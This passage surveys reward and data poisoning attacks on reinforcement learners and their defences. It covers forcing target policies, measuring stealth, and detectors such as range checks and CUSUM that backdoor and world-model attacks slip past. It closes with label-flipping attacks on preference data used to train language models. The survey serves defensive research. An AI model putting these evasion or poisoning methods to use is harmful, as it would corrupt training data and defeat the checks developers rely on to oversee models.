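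Wu and colleagues prove exactly when a solution exists. In a one-round game with payoffs between −b and b, both players must mix the same number of actions, and the required range must include some value strictly between −b and b. For a game of H rounds, the first condition applies in every state and round, and the limits on the value become −Hb and Hb. Neither condition depends on the original payoffs, so a third party can make a chosen equilibrium look as good as the payoff limits allow, whatever its original value.

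A value range has the same limitation with only one learner. In the two-state example with a margin of 0.1, the minimum-cost attack has a cost of 1.1 and gives an apparent value of 5.5. If the attacker also requires an apparent value of 10, it must set the reward to 1 for moving and 0.9 for staying. The cost rises to 1.42, and the learner still earns 0.

The exception is when the attacker may not change the rewards or transitions of the target actions. The target policy's apparent and true values are then equal, so restricting one to a range restricts the other to the same range. But a fixed target policy has a fixed true value, which poisoned rewards cannot change, and if that value lies outside the range, the problem has no solution. A constraint on true value therefore affects the solution only if the target policy has not been fixed in advance.

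### Choosing the policy as well as the rewards

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* leaves it open. The designer rules out certain actions in certain states and accepts any policy that avoids them. It then chooses new rewards so as to minimise

(Euclidean size of the reward change) − λ · (the agent's score under the original rewards),

where λ sets how much true performance matters. The agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose score under the new rewards is within ε of the best. All such policies must be admissible, and the designer counts the one with the worst true score.

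This freedom makes the problem much harder than forcing a fixed target policy, because there may be exponentially many admissible policies. The paper proves that even approximating the minimum cost is NP-hard, including when λ = 0, where true performance does not matter. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of nearly √(number of states × number of actions) of the minimum. For 100 states and five actions, the square root is about 22.

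The problem is easy when actions do not affect which state comes next. The designer can then treat each state separately, and the admissible action with the highest true reward is also the one that takes the smallest reward change to force. Suppose a state has a forbidden action worth 10 and admissible actions worth 7 and 2, and the designer needs a gap of 1. Lowering the 10 to 8 and raising the 7 to 9 is enough, a change of 2.83 in Euclidean norm. Forcing the action worth 2 would take a larger change and yield less true reward.

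When actions do affect later states, true loss and cost are still related. As in the lower bound by Ma and colleagues, changing each reward by at most k shifts values by at most k/(1 − γ). The target policy has to catch up with the truly best one, so

k ≥ ½(1 − γ) · (true performance loss),

whichever state the learner starts in. In the two-state example, always moving loses 10, so some reward must change by at least 0.5. "Leave A, stay in B" loses 1 from A, so some reward must change by at least 0.05. These are exactly the smallest changes that work, whereas the earlier bound gave 0.05 for both policies. The lower bound in *Admissible Policy Teaching* has the same form but is smaller by another factor of 1 − γ. Its upper bound also grows in proportion to the loss, but is divided by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits, so it can be very large.

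A policy with a large true loss is therefore always hard to force, but the admissible policy that is easiest to force is not always the best one. In three grid worlds with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the paper compares three ways of choosing the policy to force: taking the admissible policy with the best true score, taking the one whose worst single action has the smallest loss ℓ, and improving the best-scoring policy by local search. The table gives the designer's objective (lower is better).

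| Environment | Best true score | Smallest worst action | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the best admissible policy takes a longer path to the goal to avoid the edge, and the local search found nothing better. The policy whose worst action loses the least alternates between the starting cell and the one below it. Each step loses little, but the losses continue forever, so their total, which is their average divided by 1 − γ, is large.

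In the other two environments, the local search sacrificed some true performance to reduce the reward changes. In "action hacking", where an attacker could hijack certain actions after deployment, it led the agent to a goal worth 5 when another was worth 10. In "grass and mud", where the designer wants the agent to keep off the grass, it led the agent to a different goal than the best admissible policy would, and the true return was lower.

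Setting λ = 1 in these tests gives performance less weight than it may appear to. The score is the agent's value multiplied by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 the designer will accept a loss of 10 in value to reduce the reward changes by 1. As λ rises, forcing the best admissible policy becomes more attractive. The local search starts from that policy and accepts only improvements, so its objective is never worse than that policy's, but it works only for environments small enough to list every state.

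## How stealthy are these manipulations, and what can a defender do?

Attack papers often treat an attack as stealthy if it changes little. Ma and colleagues suggested that changing only a few rewards could make an attack harder to detect, and Li and colleagues relied on small changes to avoid detection. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) alters only a small share of records, each by a small amount. *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun and colleagues, instead uses "stealth" to mean unchanged performance in the clean environment. A defender cannot measure how much an attack changed the rewards without the original rewards.

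### What a defender can observe

A defender may be able to inspect individual rewards, reward statistics, transitions, the learned Q-values or the learner's return in a clean copy of the environment. The table applies simple checks to attacks on the two-state example. In the unaltered environment, every reward is 0 or 1, the best action in A has a Q-value of 10, and a learner that starts in A earns 10.

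| Attack | Euclidean cost | All rewards between 0 and 1? | All rewards 0 or 1? | Best Q-value in A | True return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one reward, for staying in A, to 0.85 | 0.15 | yes | no | 9 | 9 |
| Always move, ε = 0.1 | 1.1 | yes | no | 5.5 | 0 |
| Always move, ε = 1 | 2 | yes | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Always move, ε = 1, changing only staying | 2.83 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Always move, ε = 2 | 3 | no | no | 15 | 0 |

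The lowest-cost attack fails the second check because this environment never gives a reward of 0.85. The lowest-cost attack with a margin of 1 has 13 times the cost and passes every check except the last. To catch it, the defender must know which action should give a reward of 1, or test the learner in the clean environment.

Rathbun and colleagues' paper on inception attacks proposes the first check as a detector. It flags any reward outside the environment's natural range, so it never raises a false alarm. In the video game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, two earlier attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. The inception attack keeps its rewards within the range, so the detector misses it. Rathbun and colleagues call these rewards "indistinguishable" from natural ones, but they base this on a plot and report no statistical test. Their algorithm sets the reward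 at each poisoned step to the highest or lowest value seen so far, so counting extreme rewards might reveal more than the plot does.

The margin ε does not hide the attack from any of these checks. A cap G on the value gap could help only against a defender who looks for implausibly bad actions among the Q-values, and wide gaps are often natural. In the three-action version of the example, the cap also makes the attacker change the reward for waiting, which gives the defender another altered reward to find. A bound on true performance loss helps in the clean environment, as the first row of the table shows, but it does not hide the altered rewards.

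A defender can't easily judge Q-values without knowing roughly what they should be. Even if the defender knows this, an attacker can use reward shaping to adjust the Q-values. This usually raises the attack cost, so attacks with a higher cost may be harder to detect.

### Why a small change can be conspicuous

How easily a defender can detect a change depends on the natural noise in the rewards. Suppose the rewards in the two-state batch have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the defender knows the true means and the pattern of changes to look for. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the defender detects an attack with a Euclidean cost of 2 almost always when σ = 0.1, 64 per cent of the time when σ = 1 and 7 per cent of the time when σ = 10.

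The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how well two probability distributions can be told apart. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which studies falsified measurements, explains that it determines the probability of detection when there are many data. For the normally distributed rewards above, the total divergence is the squared Euclidean cost divided by 2σ². The Euclidean norm, taken relative to the noise, is therefore a fair measure of stealth when the noise is the same everywhere. The sum norm is a worse measure. It is the same for adding 1 to each of 100 rewards as for adding 100 to a single reward, but at σ = 10 the defender catches the first change 26 per cent of the time and the second almost always.

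More data also helps the defender. If the batch holds 100 records of each state-action pair instead of one, the attacker has to shift all of them to move the averages by the same amount. At σ = 10, the chance of detection rises from 7 to 64 per cent.

For transitions, *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) defines stealth as the KL divergence between the altered and true next-state probabilities, averaged over the states and actions that occur. A monitor takes longer to detect a smaller divergence. In the maze of Li and colleagues, swapping next states with probability 0.32 raises an action's chance of success from 0.3 to about 0.36. The divergence is only 0.009 per use of the action, so a monitor that allows one false alarm per 1,000 uses would need roughly 730 uses to detect the change. In the two-state example, by contrast, moving from A always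 leads to B, so a single record in which it leads back to A exposes the attack, even if the attacker changed only one record in a million.

### Rewards that change over time

A defender who does not know the true rewards can still check whether they stay the same during training. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) presents such a test for learners that choose among several actions in a single situation. After each reward, the test draws an interval around the action's average reward so far, and the interval narrows as rewards accumulate. Without an attack, all the intervals for an action are likely to contain its true mean and so share at least one point. If they share no point, the test raises an alarm. The probability of any false alarm during training is at most a level the defender chooses, such as 5 per cent.

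Earlier attacks on these learners fail the test because they push down the rewards of the other actions as training proceeds. In simulations with 10 and 30 actions, the test usually caught a well-known 2018 attack, and did so early. Wang and colleagues also prove that, against two common algorithms, an attack that avoids detection almost certainly fails if the first reward the learner receives is far enough above the target action's true mean. In the 10-action simulations, the required gap is 0.36, or 3.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the gap is smaller, the attacker can succeed without detection. For most of the other actions, the attacker does this by subtracting a fixed amount from every reward, starting with the first.

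A defender could apply the same test to each state-action pair in a Markov decision process. Suppose the rewards in the two-state example have noise of 0.1, and the learner has already stayed in A 100 times when the attacker starts reporting −1 instead of 1. Ignoring chance variation in the averages, the sixth false reward triggers the alarm. If the attacker reports −1 from the beginning, the test cannot detect the attack, because it compares an action's rewards only with one another.

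An attack planned in advance and applied from the first step would therefore pass. Attacks that change as they learn are easier to detect, including the adaptive attacks of Zhang and colleagues, the two-stage attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, and the black-box attack of Rangi and colleagues. The last of these changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, so a defender would find the shift only in the statistics of the rival actions.

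### Two detection experiments

Zhou and colleagues attack offline learners, which train on a fixed dataset. Their method groups similar state-action pairs, finds the rarest short sequences of behaviour and alters them to look like common ones. It changes states and actions by up to 5 per cent of their size and leaves the rewards unchanged. With 1 per cent of the data altered, the average return across four tasks and four algorithms fell by 83 per cent, or by 90 per cent when the attacker used features taken from a trained agent.

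| Task | Clean return | Return after poisoning 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2,203 | 285 |
| Hopper | 2,613 | 315 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,456 | 641 |
| Carla, simulated driving | 283 | 92 |

They then ran GradCon, a general anomaly detector, on data with 5 per cent of records altered instead of 1 per cent. On average, 7.8 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found 24.8 per cent of the poisoned records. These figures imply it flagged about one record in six. Its scores on clean data were almost the same, so the alterations did not make the records look more unusual. But this is only one detector, and testing the trained agent makes the attack obvious because the agent has lost most of its return.

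Hu and colleagues tested a detector designed for their own attack on world models. It compares each recorded next state with the prediction of a clean reference model and keeps a running total, known as CUSUM, of the unusually large errors along a trajectory. The defender sets the alarm threshold on clean trajectories. The attack's stealth weight ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values keep the changes closer to the model's normal prediction errors. In the table, AUC is the probability that a poisoned trajectory gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

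| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | Poisoned trajectories caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, pushing | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Robot arm, pushing | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Robot arm, pushing | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

At a weight of 0.9, detection is no better than guessing. The attack then lowers the return by only 8 per cent on the pushing task, but it does much more harm in some runs on the walking humanoid. The humanoid test used only ten poisoned and ten clean trajectories, so a detection rate of 20 per cent means that two poisoned trajectories were caught.

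A simpler attack on the pushing task again shows that an attack's detectability does not depend only on how much damage it does. This attack moved each next state directly towards lower value and reduced the return to 1,666, close to the main attack's 1,641. But it raised the average deviation from the reference model from 0.080 to 0.098, while the main attack raised it only to 0.081.

Hu and colleagues also tried TRIM, a robust training method that discards the records with the largest prediction errors, and set it to discard 20 per cent of the records. With TRIM, the return under attack on the humanoid fell from 521 to 183. They suspect that the poisoned records have ordinary prediction errors, so TRIM discards clean records instead.

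The poisoned model is easier to recognise once the agent is running, but by then the agent is already using the model to act. On the pushing task, the poisoned model's prediction error was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model. Hu and colleagues do not claim the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one, and say stronger detectors might succeed.

A defender might also check that each record starts in the state where the previous one ended. To pass this check, Hu and colleagues developed a version of the attack that writes the false state in both places. With 5 per cent of the records altered, this version lowered the return on the humanoid from 868 to 784.

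Both attacks only degrade performance, whereas a targeted attacker has to meet a value-gap condition in every relevant state and so has less freedom to choose where to hide its changes. Targeted attacks have rarely been tested directly for detectability. Wang and colleagues provide one such test, for learners with a single situation, and the range check on backdoors is another. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier papers they cite on poisoning reinforcement learners, including those by Ma, Huang and Zhang and their colleagues, do not consider detection.

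### Working backwards from a least-cost attack

The attacker's economy can give it away. A least-cost attack leaves at least one rival exactly ε below the target, and *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* uses this regularity to limit the damage. The defender sees the poisoned rewards and knows the true transition probabilities, but not the true rewards. It assumes that the attacker minimised the Euclidean norm and set the margin on policy scores. The defence then has four steps:

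1. Find the best policy under the poisoned rewards. If there was an attack, this is the target policy.
2. Compute how far each neighbour, a policy that differs in one state, scores below it. If the smallest gap is larger than any margin the defender thinks plausible, keep the policy. Otherwise, the neighbours at exactly the smallest gap are suspects.
3. Work out which true rewards could have led to these poisoned ones. A least-cost attack favours what the target policy does over what the suspects do. The defender can reverse this, but does not know by how much.
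4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case score over all the possible true rewards. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

In the two-state example with ε = 1, the poisoned rewards are 1 for moving and 0 for staying. Both neighbours score 0.95 below the target, so both are suspect. The true rewards may be lower than the poisoned ones for moving and higher for staying, by any amount, so a policy that moves more than it stays could be arbitrarily bad. Among the policies that avoid this risk, the one with the highest poisoned score moves half the time in each state. It earns 5 in the true environment, compared with 0 for the target policy and 10 for the best policy.

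The defence guarantees that the chosen policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In the example, the two scores are equal. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* also bounds the loss in true performance, provided that the chosen policy overlaps with each suspect at least as much as the target policy does. In the example, the bound is about 8.2 and the actual loss is 5. If the condition fails, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some possible true rewards.

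In a four-state chain, the target policy had a true score of −0.42 and the best policy 0.34. The defence scored 0.03, closing a little over half of the gap. In a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid world, the defence also did significantly better than the target policy whenever the assumed maximum margin was at least as large as the true one.

If the defender sets this maximum too low, it finds no suspects and adopts the target policy, but if it sets the maximum too high, it may mistake honest rewards for poisoned ones. In the unaltered two-state example, always staying scores only 0.05 more than its closest alternatives. A defender that allows for margins of up to 0.95, as it must to counter the attack above, would treat these rewards as poisoned too. It would again move half the time and earn 5 instead of 10. No setting in this example both counters the attack and avoids this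 loss when the rewards are honest.

The defence also depends on exact ties. In the experiments, random noise added after the attack hid some suspects and lowered the defender's score. Accepting near-ties helped with noise but could reduce performance without it. In the two-state example, an attacker who adds 0.01 to the reward for moving from A breaks the tie. The defender then has one suspect instead of two and earns 3.3 instead of 5. An attacker using a penalty method may break ties unintentionally, because its gaps fall short of ε by amounts that can differ between actions.

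If the attack is not least-cost, the defence can do harm. Suppose the example has the third action, "wait", with a true reward of −5, and the attacker raises this reward to 0.01. Waiting now appears closer in value to the target policy than staying does, so the defender suspects only the neighbouring policies that wait. It moves half the time and waits half the time, which earns −25, whereas the target policy would have earned 0. The attack cost rises from 2 to about 7.4. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* leaves attackers who anticipate the defence and environments too large for a table to future work.

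### Other defences

Many learners already clip rewards to a fixed range, which stops some attacks. In the two-state example, clipping to between 0 and 1 defeats the attack that changes only the rewards for staying. It doesn't stop the smallest attack with a margin of 2, because clipping turns rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 into 1 and 0, and the learner still moves. A tighter limit on how much an attacker can change each reward gives stronger protection. Zhang and colleagues prove that Q-learning is safe when this limit is below a certain threshold. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that the structure of some environments protects even a learner with no special defence against attacks that make only small changes to the rewards.

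A defender can use robust estimates instead of plain averages. The median of 100 rewards barely changes if an attacker adds 100 to one of them, but it rises by 1 if the attacker adds 1 to all of them. Wang and colleagues describe several robust learners for problems with a single situation, including one based on medians, and note that these learners trade higher regret for their robustness.

A defender can also try to prove that a limited amount of poisoning makes no difference. *COPA* (2022) does this for policies learned from fixed datasets. One way is to split the data into separate parts, train a policy on each and let the policies vote on every action. If 35 of 50 policies favour one action and 15 favour another, an attacker has to alter records in at least ten parts to produce a tie.

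Checking data against trusted samples is simple and effective where a defender can get them. If the attacker has altered 1 per cent of the records, a random audit of 300 will include at least one altered record 95 per cent of the time, but the auditor must be able to find out what each record should have been. Where rewards are noisy, the defender must measure them repeatedly. For one state-action pair, detecting a shift of one standard deviation of the noise takes about 16 trusted measurements, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 1 per cent chance of missing the shift.

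Testing the finished policy in a clean environment would expose most of the attacks in this section, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears. Some defences look for the trigger while the agent is running. Rathbun and colleagues point out that most backdoor attacks work with many different triggers, so an attacker can choose one that a given defence misses. Zhou and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible sequences and generating extra data for rare situations, but they did not test either idea.

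### Who can alter the rewards?

Write access is a strong assumption when the developer's own code computes the rewards. A developer who downloads a dataset can often recompute the rewards from the recorded states and actions, which exposes any altered reward. Zhou and colleagues consider a malicious contributor to an open dataset. On Walker2D with one algorithm, an attacker who could see only 1 per cent of the data cut the return by 70 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain access through a compromised logging system, a data-aggregation service or an insider.

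Rewards that come from people are harder to recompute. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who flips some of these labels to produce a target policy. The learner uses direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. The attacker aims for a policy close to the target, so the attack has no value gap to enforce.

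The analysis assumes a policy whose preferences are linear in a set of features. Each label pulls the policy's parameters towards the preferred answer with a strength between 0 and 1. A flipped label pulls the other way, and the two strengths add up to 1. Flipping a label therefore shifts the slope of the training loss by a fixed amount, regardless of the current parameters. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose combined shifts make the slope zero at the target policy. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

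Each flip causes a shift of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. An attacker therefore needs at least g/(2β) flips to reach the target exactly, where g is the length of the gradient at the target. If g = 20 and β = 0.1, that is at least 100 flips. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. A defender could use these conditions to certify that particular targets are safe from such attacks.

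In experiments on real preference data, the researchers first chose which labels to flip and used the resulting policy as the target, so a solution always existed. With 50 comparisons, both of their methods found all seven flips, and the retrained policy was about 0.22 away from the clean one and 0.01 from the target. A second test used 401 comparisons and ten flips. These results show that the search can work when the target is reachable, but not that an attacker could force an arbitrary policy on a large language model. For more complex policies, the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters.

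Flipped labels could be hard to notice, because people often disagree about which answer is better. If a second person would disagree with 25 per cent of the honest labels, flipping 2.5 per cent of all labels, about the share in the second test, would raise disagreement only to 26.25 per cent. With the same error rates as before, a defender would need about 19,000 second opinions to detect the difference.
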